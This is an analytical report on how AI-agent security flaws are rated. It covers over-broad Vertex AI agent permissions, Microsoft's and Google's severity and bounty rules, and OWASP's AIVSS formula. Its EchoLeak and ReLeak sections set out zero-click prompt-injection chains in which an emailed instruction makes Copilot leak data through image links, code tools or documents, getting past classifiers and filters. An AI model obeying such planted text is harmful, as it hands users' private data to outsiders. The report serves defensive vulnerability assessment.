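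The documentation became more useful. In July 2025 Google told customers on its setup page that their agents ran as the default service agent and explained how to give it more roles (Google Cloud). By August 2026 Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* listed a custom account and a newer option, agent identity, marked as recommended. Customers who choose neither still get the default service agent, although Google may have reduced its permissions since the two studies.

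Google has not publicly explained its position, but there is a reasonable case for it. Anyone who can update an agent can run code as that agent, so customers should grant this permission only to people they trust with the agent's data, as they should with permission to change the software on a server. Customers can also replace the agent's identity, and suddenly cutting that identity's permissions would break working agents that rely on them.

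This argument assumes that customers know what they are granting. An administrator who lets a contractor edit the currency converter would have to know that this also lets the contractor read every file in the project, which the permission's name does not suggest. Unit 42 similarly warns that the security implications of a documented behaviour "may not be immediately obvious".

I think Google's own rules for custom accounts are at least as telling, because a developer who deploys an agent under such an account must also hold a role that allows them to use that account.

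XM Cyber lists only the update permission as the starting point for taking over the default identity. Google evidently recognizes that letting someone deploy code under an account lets them use that account, but its check for this does not cover the default identity.

Customers are usually responsible for narrowing permissions, because only they know which files an agent needs. But here Google created the account, chose its role and fixed its scopes, and customers could not change the scopes. Google also concedes in its access-control documentation that its predefined roles often contain more permissions than a customer needs. A sensible split is for the provider to start an agent with almost no permissions and for the customer to add what the task requires. Until then, customers have to find the problem themselves, because a behaviour that the provider calls intended is unlikely to get a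 CVE or show up in a vulnerability scan.

### A flaw across tenants that Google fixed

Google treated a report from Tenable very differently. Vertex AI Workbench hosts notebooks, documents in which data scientists write and run code. In one mode, a notebook runs as a single named user, and Google places that user's credentials in the notebook's metadata. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Vertex AI Workbench Cross-Tenant Full Account Takeover* describes how an attacker could create such a notebook in their own project and name a victim at any other company as its user.

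The weakness was in a start-up script that sent the notebook's status and credentials to a web address that the notebook's creator could set. The script normally ran before the victim's credentials arrived, so it could not leak them, but an upgrade ran it again afterwards. If the victim had authorised Workbench to use their account, they only had to click the button that opens the notebook.

Tenable reported the flaw on 23 November 2025. Google accepted the report ten days later and rated the flaw S1 for severity. It paid a bounty in January, assigned a CVE identifier in February and confirmed the fix on 17 February 2026, 86 days after the report. Google now blocks the settings that redirected the script and has removed the script from new Workbench images.

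CVSS does not explain the difference in treatment. The vectors below are illustrative.

| Finding | CVSS 3.1 vector | Score | Google's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Engine: read all the project's storage | AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N/S:C/C:H/I:N/A:N | 7.7 | Working as intended; later, new documentation |
| Ray: read and write storage and BigQuery | AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N/S:C/C:H/I:H/A:N | 9.6 | Working as intended |
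| Workbench: take over another tenant's account | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R/S:C/C:H/I:H/A:H | 9.6 | Bounty, CVE and fix |

The Workbench attacker needs no privileges because anyone can open a Google Cloud account, but the victim has to click. Tenable rated the flaw High, although it also used the word "critical" in its summary. High is the right label if the attack is considered complex because the upgrade must follow the victim's click, which gives a score of 8.3. Treating the whole customer project as one system would leave the scope unchanged for the two XM Cyber findings and lower their scores to 6.5 and 8.1. Even then, the Ray finding is roughly as severe as the flaw that Google fixed.

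The Workbench attack and the XM Cyber cases differ in whose boundary the attacker crosses. The Workbench attack crosses the boundary between tenants, which is the provider's central promise to maintain, and the victim's employer could not have prevented it by cleaning up its own project. In the XM Cyber cases, the attacker already has an account that the customer issued and can withdraw.

That explains most, but not all, of Google's behaviour. The security company Varonis found that anyone with basic permissions in Dialogflow CX, Google's platform for building chatbots, could insert code into a chatbot. All the chatbots in a project ran this code in one shared environment with excessive privileges, so one compromised chatbot could control the rest. This attack also stayed within a single customer's project, yet Google patched it between April and June 2026, according to SC Media's *Google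 Cloud Dialogflow CX vulnerability allowed AI agent hijacking* (2026). Google may have done so because the attacker could overwrite files in that environment, whereas on Agent Engine the code only used permissions that Google had granted on purpose.

### What a narrower identity changes

Least privilege means giving each program only the permissions its task requires. Google's agent identity applies this to agents by giving each one its own identity, which starts with permission to call models, write logs and use its own sessions and memories. In November 2025 Google still recommended this feature for test environments only (Google Cloud's *Use agent identity with Vertex AI Agent Engine*), so the safer option was barely ready for real use when XM Cyber published its findings two months later.

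Suppose the insurer moves its claims assistant to Agent Engine, in a project that also holds staff records, database backups and the personnel department's assistant. An attacker then runs code inside the claims assistant.

| What the attacker can reach | Default service agent, as the researchers found it | Agent identity with read access to the claims bucket |
|---|---|---|
| Stored files | Claims, staff records and backups | Claims only |
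| Chats and memories | Those of both assistants | Those of the claims assistant |
| Use of a copied token | The researchers extracted the token and used it | Google refuses it outside the agent's own environment |
| Other agents under the same identity | The personnel assistant | None |

The narrow identity keeps the attacker away from the staff records and backups, but the attacker can still read every customer's claim because the assistant needs those files to do its job. The CVSS score reflects little of this improvement. Confidentiality is still High, and if the scorer now rates Scope as Unchanged, the score drops from 7.7 to 6.5.

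Google protects against copied tokens by tying each token to a certificate that belongs to the agent. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* explains that customers can switch this protection off, though Google strongly discourages it. The protection doesn't stop malicious code from using the token inside the agent, so the agent's permissions matter more. Google also lets an organisation set a boundary that limits which resources an agent can reach, whatever permissions it is granted later. This would guard against the administrator's mistake that worried Unit 42.

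Developers can narrow access further by having an agent act with the authority of the person it is serving. Google's system supports this for outside services that use the OAuth sign-in standard, and logs then record both the agent and the user (Google Cloud). If the insurer's claims system worked this way, the assistant could fetch only the claims of the customer who had signed in. In November 2026 Google made the service that manages these credentials generally available and began previewing a way for agents to sign in to AWS and Azure without permanent keys, according to Help Net Security's *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* (2026).

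Narrow identities take work to maintain. If the insurer deletes an agent and deploys a replacement, the replacement has a new identity, and somebody must grant its permissions again. The old grants stay in the project's policies until somebody removes them. Google's system also allows a team to grant one broad role to all its agents. A team that redeploys often will be tempted to do this, which would bring back much of the original problem.

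Google Cloud claims in *What's new in IAM* that its approach "ensures agents only have the privileges they need". This is a fair description of agent identity, but not of the default service agent the researchers examined.

Least privilege also cannot stop an attacker from misusing a permission that the agent needs. Google demonstrated this with a test in which a customer with a $149 order tells an AI support agent to refund $10,000. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026) reports that Google recommends a separate service account for each agent and a gateway outside the model that enforces a limit on each transaction. The insurer's assistant has the same weakness, because it has to be able to approve payments. Narrower permissions would protect the staff records, but only a payment limit or a human check would stop an inflated repair bill.

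## EchoLeak and Microsoft's severity table for AI flaws

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that runs on Microsoft's servers and answers questions about a company's emails, chats and documents. It can read only what the employee using it may read, which is a tighter limit than the one on the default Vertex AI agents, but this would not have stopped an outsider from stealing the employee's data. In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, told Microsoft that a single email could make Copilot send private information to an attacker. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak, and it received the identifier CVE-2025-32711.

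EchoLeak depends on prompt injection, which no patch is likely to remove permanently. But it has a CVE, two CVSS scores and an SSVC entry, and Microsoft has a severity table that covers such flaws. The case therefore shows what people are rating when they rate a prompt injection.

### How an email became an instruction

When an employee asks Copilot a question, the software searches the employee's mailbox and files for related text and adds the results to the prompt along with the question. Anyone can add text to that mailbox by sending an email. The attack exploited this in four steps.

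1. The attacker sends the employee an email that contains instructions for the model.
2. Some time later, the employee asks Copilot about an everyday matter, such as the company's rules on leave. The search retrieves the attacker's email because part of its text resembles the question.
3. The model follows the instructions in the email. They direct it to pick out the most sensitive information in its context, which includes the conversation so far and everything the search has brought in.
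4. The model puts this information into the web address of an image in its reply. The employee's browser tries to load the image, and the request takes the information to a server that the attacker controls.

The last step works because a browser sends the full address whenever it requests a picture. If the address contains a sentence from a confidential report, the server's owner receives that sentence even if the picture doesn't exist. Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee never has to open the email or follow a link. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Aim Labs described it as the first zero-click attack found in an AI product.

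*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) describes several defences that Microsoft had in place. A classifier was supposed to keep emails with injected instructions away from the model. Filters stripped Copilot's replies of links and images that pointed to outside addresses. A content security policy limited the domains from which the browser could load images. The researchers got past all of them, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral) analyses the attack as a chain of such bypasses.

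These defences failed for two different reasons. The classifier has to recognise hostile intent in ordinary language, and an attacker can phrase the same request in endless ways. The filters and the policy only had to enforce exact rules, but those rules left gaps. Microsoft can permanently close a gap in a rule, but it can only make a classifier harder to evade.

Willison calls EchoLeak an example of the "lethal trifecta". A system is open to this kind of theft if it can read private data, processes text from untrusted sources and can send data out. Aim Labs proposed the term "LLM scope violation", which is unrelated to the Scope metric in CVSS, for an attack in which untrusted text makes a model use other data in its context. Willison sees no need for the term, because models have never been able to account for where a token came from. He is right that the mechanism is old. The trifecta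 is also more useful for assessing a system, because removing any one of the three conditions stops the theft.

Microsoft finished the fix in May 2025, about four months after the report, and published the CVE on 11 June. It made the change on its own servers, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212* (2025), so customers had nothing to install. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports no evidence that criminals ever used the flaw, and Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's assurance that attackers did not access user data. Microsoft runs the service and is in the best position to know, but it also has an interest in the answer, and outsiders have no logs to check it.

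### Why EchoLeak has scores of 9.3 and 7.5

Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3, which is critical, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it 7.5, which is high. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) contains both CVSS 3.1 vectors, which differ on two of the eight base metrics, scope and integrity. In both, the attacker works over the network, needs no preparation, account or help from a user, can read everything and cannot take the service down.

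| | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Integrity | Low | None |
| ISC (combined damage) | 1 − (0.44 × 0.78) = 0.6568 | 1 − 0.44 = 0.56 |
| Impact | 7.52 × 0.6278 − 3.25 × 0.6368^15 = 4.717 | 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595 |
| Exploitability | 3.887 | 3.887 |
| Base score | RoundUp(1.08 × 8.604) = 9.3 | RoundUp(7.482) = 7.5 |

Changing only the scope in NVD's vector raises the score to 8.6, and changing only integrity to Low raises it to 8.2. EchoLeak becomes critical only when the scorer makes both changes.

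The record does not include either scorer's reasons. Microsoft may have treated Copilot as the vulnerable component and the mailbox and documents as separate from it, in which case the harm extends beyond the vulnerable component. NVD may have treated Microsoft 365 as one system, or reasoned that Copilot already had permission to read everything it leaked. Both views of scope are defensible. NVD's choice on integrity is harder to defend, because the researchers also got Copilot to omit the malicious email from the sources for its answer, which alters what the employee sees. Microsoft's one-sentence description of the CVE mentions only disclosure, so an analyst who relied on it would have had no reason to rate integrity Low.

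Neither Microsoft nor NVD counted the employee's question to Copilot as user interaction. If they had, Microsoft's score would have been 8.2 and NVD's 6.5. Their choice is sensible, since nobody can avoid the attack by being careful.

Microsoft's vector also includes temporal values, which record that there was no proven attack code, that an official fix existed and that the report was confirmed. The first two multiply the base score by 0.91 and 0.95, and the third leaves it unchanged. The result is 8.1, so the flaw was high rather than critical under Microsoft's complete vector on the day of publication. The Hacker News gave the base score, as most people who quote CVSS do.

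On 14 June 2025, CISA recorded its SSVC ratings for the flaw. It rated exploitation as "none", judged that criminals could automate the attack, and rated the technical impact as "total". Two CVSS vectors show little or no damage to integrity and none to availability, but SSVC also counts impact as total if an exploit discloses all the information on the vulnerable system. With these ratings, CISA's decision tree gives Attend for a system of high importance and Track for any other. Aim Labs had publicly described the attack three days earlier, so CISA could have rated exploitation as "proof of concept" instead. The action for a company that depends on Copilot would still have been Attend, although there was no update to install.

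EPSS does worse with a flaw of this kind. On 16 November 2026, eighteen months after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, EPSS estimated a 7.2% chance that the flaw would be exploited within the next 30 days, higher than its estimate for about 94% of CVEs. The estimate may reflect the attention the flaw attracted or continued attempts at the attack. NVIDIAScape, which remains open on every unpatched GPU server, had an estimate of 0.17% in June. A company that prioritized its work by EPSS would rank EchoLeak, which is already fixed, far above NVIDIAScape, which might let an outsider take over its hardware.

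### Microsoft's severity table

Companies that receive vulnerability reports from outside researchers need a way to decide which flaws to fix first and which reports to reject. In August 2023, Microsoft added a severity table for AI flaws to its "bug bar", the guide its security staff use to rate reports (Microsoft, 2023). The table was meant to give researchers and Microsoft's engineers a common framework for discussing a flaw's impact.

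The original table had three categories. Inference manipulation, which includes prompt injection, means changing a model's response to particular requests without altering the model. Model manipulation means tampering with the model itself, for instance by adding false records to its training data. Inferential information disclosure means using a model's answers to work out secrets about its training data, its design or other people's inputs.

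Microsoft has since revised the table and renamed it *Microsoft Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems*. The edition online in June 2026 has no section on model manipulation, so it offers no standard rating for poisoned training data. Microsoft reserves the right to classify unlisted flaws at its discretion. It could therefore still rate a poisoning report, but the researcher could not predict the result. These are the main ratings in that edition.

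| What the attacker can do | Microsoft's rating |
|---|---|
| Use prompt injection to steal another user's data or perform privileged actions as that user, with no user interaction | Critical |
| The same, if the user has to click at least once | Important |
| Use prompt injection only to influence the model's output | No severity rating |
| Copy a confidential model through its answers | Critical |
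| Reconstruct confidential training records, or infer sensitive facts about the people in them | Important |
| Work out whether a confidential record was in the training data | Moderate |
| Extract another user's confidential input | Important |
| Extract the system prompt | Not a vulnerability |

Prompt injection therefore has no rating of its own. Microsoft rates what the injected instructions achieve, so the same sentence hidden in an email can be Critical in one product and unrated in another. David C similarly advises judging an injection by the worst that the tools allow, but a researcher who reports to Microsoft has to demonstrate what an attacker can do.

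Requiring a click lowers a flaw's severity from Critical to Important because the attack can fail at that step. The employee may be suspicious of the link, or the company's email software may block it. The attacker also has to succeed with each victim separately. Without the click, one message sent to ten thousand mailboxes could work wherever somebody uses the assistant normally, and staff training would not help. EchoLeak needs no click and fits the Critical row.

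The system prompt is the instructions that a developer places before a user's words. Microsoft does not explain in the table why it excludes extracting this text, but the exclusion makes sense. Nothing reliably stops a model from repeating its instructions, so a developer should assume that users can read them. If the insurer had put a database password in the claims assistant's instructions, a leak would do real damage, but the insurer's mistake would be putting it there. Keeping the prompt secret may still slow attackers down, since knowing a rule's wording helps them argue around it.

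For disclosure through a model's answers, the rating depends on how confidential the information is. An attacker must also be able to infer it with sufficient confidence, though Microsoft sets no number for this. The resulting ratings are much lower than in some academic proposals. Fazelnia and colleagues' sample entry gave 9.0 to an attack that reveals whether a person's data was in a training set, which Microsoft would rate Moderate at most. However, Microsoft ranks customers' trade secrets and medical details below the vendor's own property, since it rates disclosure of another user's confidential input as Important and disclosure of a confidential model as Critical. The reason may be the number of customers who depend on the model, but the order also suits a company that owns valuable models.

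### When influencing the output is harmful in itself

Microsoft treats an attack that only steers a model's output as a content-related issue. It lists eleven kinds of content, including hate speech, false information about elections and help with weapons, and decides only whether a report is in scope for investigation. It says this classification applies "at this stage", so it may add severity ratings later.

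There are practical reasons to keep such reports separate. Almost anyone can get a chatbot to produce something silly, that user is often the only person affected, and Microsoft would have no specific line of code to fix. Counting each case as a vulnerability would also make reports about stolen data harder to find.

The separation works badly when people act on the output. Suppose an employee asks Copilot for a supplier's bank details, and an attacker's email has made the model give the attacker's account number instead. No private data leaves the company, and Copilot performs no privileged action because the employee makes the payment. Under the table's wording, the attacker has only influenced the output. The nearest content category, information integrity, does not fit either, because it covers attempts to mislead the public. The company could lose more money this way than through a leaked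 email.

The severity of an injection in the insurer's claims assistant depends on the assistant's design. If the hidden line in the repairer's quote makes the assistant approve the payment while a customer is only asking about it, the injection meets Microsoft's description of Critical. If the customer has to press a button to confirm, the rating drops to Important. If the assistant has no payment tool and only tells the customer that the price is fair, Microsoft's scheme provides no severity, even though the insurer may still overpay. The insurer would be wise to rate that case itself, according to how often staff and customers rely on such answers without checking them.

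### SearchLeak: one click, three ratings

A Copilot flaw from 2026 tested the rule about clicks. Varonis, the security company that also found the Dialogflow flaw, discovered that a link to a genuine Microsoft address could make Copilot's enterprise search leak a victim's data. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) lists the exposed data as emails, meeting details, private files and one-time login codes. The attack combined an injected prompt with two ordinary web flaws, and the victim only had to click the link once.

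Microsoft assigned the flaw CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June 2026, according to The Next Web, and has fixed it. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored it 6.5, or medium, because it needs user interaction, while NVD scored it 7.5 because it judged that none is needed. But The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft also labelled the flaw critical.

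| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|
| What the victim does | Asks Copilot an ordinary question | Clicks a link |
| Microsoft's CVSS 3.1 score | 9.3 | 6.5 |
| NVD's CVSS 3.1 score | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Microsoft's own label | Critical | Critical |
| Rating that Microsoft's table suggests | Critical | Important |

NVD's view of SearchLeak is hard to understand, since clicking an attacker's link is the standard example of user interaction. Adding user interaction to NVD's vector for EchoLeak lowers the score from 7.5 to 6.5, which matches Microsoft's score for SearchLeak. But Microsoft had given EchoLeak a changed scope and some loss of integrity. The same choices for SearchLeak, with the click included, would give 8.2. Both attacks make Copilot send an employee's files to a stranger, so it is unclear why Microsoft treated only one as crossing a security boundary.

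The critical label also departs from the published table, which rates a theft that needs a click as Important. Microsoft offers its ratings as guidelines and takes ease of exploitation into account. It may have decided that the click was too weak a safeguard here, because the link led to a real Microsoft domain that people and email filters would trust. That exception would be reasonable, but it would also mean that counting clicks is a poor substitute for estimating how likely a victim is to click.

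### Google's reward rules for AI flaws

Google publishes what it will pay for different AI flaws, which gives a rough idea of how it ranks them. According to Google's *How we're securing the AI frontier*, it launched a separate reward programme for AI products on 6 October 2025, after paying more than $430,000 for AI-related reports under its earlier rules. Those rules covered "abuse risks". Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* describe these risks as often inherent in a product's features, so Google adds protections instead of removing the feature. This is also a fair description of prompt injection.

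Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* explains that Google's program counts a report as an AI issue if interaction with a generative model is integral to the flaw. The maximum reward depends on the kind of harm and on the product. Google's flagship products include Search, the Gemini apps and the main Workspace applications, such as Gmail and Drive. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists top base rewards of $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data and $15,000 for one that steals sensitive data. Bonuses can raise a single payment to $30,000. The cap is $5,000 each for stealing a model, manipulating a victim's context and making phishing easier, according to Particle News' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*.

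Google's AI bounty program covers some prompt injections, although SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine report that prompt injection is out of scope. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* mentions two of Google's own examples of qualifying injections, one that makes Google Home unlock a door and another that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker. Google excludes injections that only change what a model writes, as it does jailbreaks and alignment problems. It asks people to report these through the feedback buttons in its products, which collect details of the model and the conversation. A Google equivalent of EchoLeak in Gmail would be eligible for up to $15,000 before any bonus.

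### Where Microsoft and Google draw the line

Both companies count an injected instruction as a vulnerability only when it causes a specific harm beyond bad text, but they rank those harms differently.

| Attack | Microsoft | Google, flagship products |
|---|---|---|
| Acting as the victim | Critical, or Important with a click | Up to $20,000 |
| Stealing the victim's data | Critical, or Important with a click | Up to $15,000 |
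| Stealing a confidential model | Critical | Up to $5,000 |
| Jailbreaks and harmful content | No severity; investigated if in scope | No reward; feedback button |

Microsoft gives data theft and unauthorised actions the same severity rating, while Google pays a third more for reports of unauthorised actions. The two companies disagree far more about model theft, which is at the top of Microsoft's scale and near the bottom of Google's. Rewards differ from severity ratings, however, because a company may pay less for reports of attacks that are easy to attempt or that it can detect in other ways.

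Microsoft and Google also treat the victim's role differently. Microsoft asks whether the victim had to do anything, while Google asks whether sensitive information leaked without the user's approval. The click that SearchLeak requires would move it down a row in Microsoft's table, but would not disqualify it under Google's test, because the victim never approved the theft. Google's test is better for agents because people click on things all day, whereas a button that states the amount and recipient of a payment gives them a real chance to refuse.

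Google will also let outsiders see more of how it applies its rules. According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, it will automatically publish reports that researchers submit from 1 December 2026 and that earn $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after the fix. The rule covers its main Google and Alphabet programme. If it extends to AI rewards, the public will see the best-paid reports of data theft and of attacks that change a victim's account or data, but not reports in the $5,000 categories, such as model theft, because even the largest bonus would leave them below $10,000. Rejected reports, which would reveal the most about which flaws Google considers eligible, will stay private unless the researchers publish them.

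One difficulty for both companies is that AI systems are probabilistic. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) points out that AI vulnerabilities often fall outside traditional threat models, which makes them harder to classify, report and repair. An injection that works one time in five is harder to reproduce, and a company could close the report after a few failed attempts. Google requires reporters to verify their findings and demonstrate a clear threat. This filters out speculative reports, which matters because AI tools write so many reports that Google now receives 15 times as many duplicates as in 2023.

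The more serious objection is that both companies give their high ratings only to complete attacks. A complete attack needs a way in, through text that the model obeys, and a way out, through a link, a file or a tool. A researcher who finds only the way in has found an unrated content issue. When a researcher reports a complete attack, the vendor can mark the report as fixed after closing only the way out. Willison's analysis implies that an attacker who finds another way out could then still use the same way in.

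### ReLeak: three more ways out

The researchers who found EchoLeak tested this prediction. Their company now belongs to the network security firm Cato Networks, and on 3 December 2026 they published three new zero-click attacks on Copilot under the name ReLeak. They used AI agents to write and test malicious prompts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that each attack again began with an email that Microsoft's injection defences failed to stop, but the data left in a different way.

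| Way out | CVE | Date of fix in 2026 | Public score in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot's code tool sent data to an outside server, although Microsoft had isolated it from the network | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September | 8.6 |
| Copilot wrote the data into a link inside a new document, and a background service at Microsoft opened the link | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November | None |
| Copilot wrote the data into an image's address, and Microsoft's search engine Bing fetched it | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November | None |

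The researchers reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, so the image attack stayed open for at least 87 days after the report. The document attack could leak data even after the employee closed the chat, because the background service processed new files on its own schedule.

The researchers know of no customers who were attacked in this way. Some coverage suggests otherwise. The TechRadar article by Fadilpašić (2026), *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, refers to a "campaign" that aims to steal data from victims, but the hackers were the researchers themselves.

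Microsoft scored the code tool flaw 8.6, which is what its EchoLeak vector gives without the small loss of integrity. Other vectors also produce 8.6, but this one would suit an attack that only reads data. On the CVSS scale, the code tool flaw is high and EchoLeak is critical, even though in both cases an outsider sends one email and gets the same files. Under Microsoft's table, both should be Critical because both are thefts of another user's data with no interaction.

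The researchers complain that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak, and the record partly supports them. Microsoft fixed each leak it learned about, so an attacker in late 2026 had to find new ways to get data out. But the injected email still worked, and Copilot had gained the ability to run code and create files, which gave the researchers two of their three routes. Microsoft could weaken the attack at its source by blocking Copilot from contacting any outside address while its context contains a stranger's email. This restriction would follow from Willison's trifecta, but it would disable many features that customers pay for, since nearly every mailbox contains strangers' emails.

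The document and image flaws had reserved CVE identifiers but no public CVE records when the researchers described them. A company that wanted to rate them had to rely on the researchers' account and its own judgement.

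## AIVSS: a scoring system for AI agents

Microsoft and Google wrote their rules for their own products, so a company that finds a weakness in an agent it built needs another way to rate that weakness. OWASP's Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is an attempt to provide one.

Huang (2026), one of the project's leaders, announced version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, and no later release appears to have followed. In the 2025 draft, version 0.5, OWASP planned to publish version 1.0 next, so the system is still unfinished.

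OWASP uses a SQL injection flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0 to show why an agent's abilities should raise a flaw's score. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but it can do much more harm in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor. OWASP would therefore move it from high to critical.

### The ten factors

The assessor scores the agent on each of ten factors, giving 0 if the characteristic is absent, 0.5 if it is present in a limited form, and 1 if it is fully present.

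| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in a sandbox or on non-critical tasks | Acts alone in live or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can write, within a tight list of permitted uses | Broad, powerful tools, such as control of cloud accounts |
| Language | Accepts structured inputs only | Uses ordinary language for searches and answers | Ordinary language directly drives tools and plans |
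| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals, such as one user's location | Broad signals drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Results vary within strict limits | Results vary widely, with weak limits |
| Opacity | Full logs of its decisions | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Remembers one session | Remembers across sessions |
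| Identity | One fixed identity | Limited switches, for instance for each tool | Takes on new roles or crosses tenant boundaries while running |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Complex coordination among agents |
| Self-modification | Fixed set-up | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

The AIVSS factors are a good list of questions to ask about an agent, but they have gaps. The identity factor measures whether an agent's identity changes, not how much that identity can access. The default Vertex AI service agent could read every stored file in a customer's project, but it would score 0 on this factor because its identity was fixed. The tools factor might reflect that access if the assessor counts the permissions behind the agent's tools.

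All ten factors also count equally. OWASP publishes a matrix showing which factors matter most for each kind of risk (persistence, context and opacity for memory poisoning, for example), but the matrix does not affect the calculation.

### From ten answers to a score

The ten answers add up to a factor sum between 0 and 10, which goes into two formulas.

```
AARS  = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier
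AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor
```

The uplift, called the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS), closes part of the gap between the flaw's CVSS score and 10, so the total can never exceed 10. The CVSS score must be a version 4.0 base score. NVIDIA and Microsoft published version 3.1 scores for NVIDIAScape and EchoLeak, so an assessor would have to rescore both flaws before using AIVSS.

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP sets the default at 0.97 because many attacks on agents are written in ordinary language, which needs no compiling, and because attackers can use AI agents to turn a published description into a working attack. Both are sound reasons for treating a published attack almost like an active one, but they don't explain why an assessor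 who knows of no exploit should start from 0.97.

The mitigation factor is 1.00 for absent or ineffective protections, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones, meaning those that have been validated and hold under real operating conditions. The default is 1.00, so the assessor has to justify anything lower. OWASP sets the floor at 0.67 because agents behave unpredictably, and it argues that no safeguard can anticipate or suppress all of that behaviour. The designers chose 0.67 by consensus and call it provisional. They intend to adjust it when organisations report how well their mitigations work.

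In one of OWASP's worked examples, a disgruntled employee with high privileges plants material in the database that a company's public relations agent searches, and the agent leaks internal information. The flaw's CVSS score is only 5.8 because the attacker needs inside access and considerable skill. The agent scores 1 each for autonomy, language, context, opacity, persistence and self-modification, 0.5 each for tools, non-determinism and multi-agent work, and 0 for identity, for a total of 7.5.

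- Gap = 10 − 5.8 = 4.2
- AARS = 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97 = 3.0555
- AIVSS = (5.8 + 3.0555) × 1.0 = 8.8555, which rounds to 8.9 and is high

If attackers were already using this method, the multiplier would rise to 1.00 and the score to 9.0, which is critical.

The full point for self-modification is hard to justify. OWASP awards it because the agent changes its own context by retrieving documents, but the agent only reads a database that the employee altered. That counts as a fixed set-up under the rubric above, and OWASP gave the same scenario 0 on this factor in version 0.5. A 0 here would make the overall score 8.4.

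### What the formula does to a flaw

The first formula is easier to judge in another form. Call the factor sum divided by 10, times the threat multiplier, *w*. For a flaw without mitigation, a little algebra gives:

```
AIVSS = (1 − w) × CVSS + w × 10
```

The score is a weighted average of the CVSS score and the maximum score of 10, where *w* is the weight on 10. With a factor sum of 7.5 and the default multiplier, *w* is 0.7275, so the CVSS score gets just over a quarter of the weight. Every unmitigated flaw in such an agent therefore scores at least 7.3, which is high. The formula has no exception for a bug with a CVSS score of 0, meaning that it does no damage, so even that bug would score 7.3.

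| Factor sum | AIVSS score for a flaw that scores 0.1 in CVSS | Lowest CVSS score that becomes critical |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 8.7 |
| 5.0 | 4.9 | 8.0 |
| 7.5 | 7.3 | 6.2 |
| 9.5 | 9.2 | Any |

In one of its examples, OWASP gives a factor sum of 9.5 to an agent that coordinates other agents, so a sum that high is realistic. Any flaw in that agent, however trivial, would be rated critical.

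Mitigation has the opposite effect. It multiplies the whole score, so it caps the score of every flaw in every agent. These are the possible scores for an agent with a factor sum of 7.5.

| Mitigation | Possible scores | Possible ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None or weak (1.00) | 7.3 to 10.0 | High, critical |
| Partial (0.83) | 6.1 to 8.3 | Medium, high |
| Strong (0.67) | 4.9 to 6.7 | Medium |

When mitigation is strong, a cosmetic bug and a complete takeover of the host are both rated medium, so the rating depends more on the assessor's view of the safeguards than on the flaw.

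The mitigation factor also conflicts with OWASP's stated design. OWASP describes the CVSS score as the "baseline risk floor", to which the agent's capabilities add, but the factor shrinks the CVSS score along with the uplift. OWASP's example of a malicious open-source library, which gives an attacker control of the host, has a CVSS score of 9.3 and an AIVSS score of 9.7. Strong mitigation would lower the AIVSS score to 6.5, well below the floor of 9.3.

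There is a case for letting safeguards lower a score, since a protection that blocks an attack reduces the danger. CVSS requires the assessor to record what the protection does, while AIVSS applies the same discount whether or not the protection is relevant to the flaw. The argument for the 0.67 floor concerns only the unpredictable behaviour of agents, so it would make more sense to apply the factor to the uplift alone. The library flaw would then score 9.6.

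### The ten published examples

OWASP works through one example for each of its ten core risks, all with a multiplier of 0.97 and no mitigation.

| Example | CVSS 4.0 | Factor sum | AIVSS 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4, critical | 9.0 | 9.9, critical |
| Access control violation | 8.7, high | 8.0 | 9.7, critical |
| Cascading failures | 7.1, high | 8.0 | 9.4, critical |
| Exploitation of a coordinating agent | 9.4, critical | 9.5 | 10.0, critical |
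| Identity impersonation | 7.4, high | 7.5 | 9.3, critical |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8, medium | 7.5 | 8.9, high |
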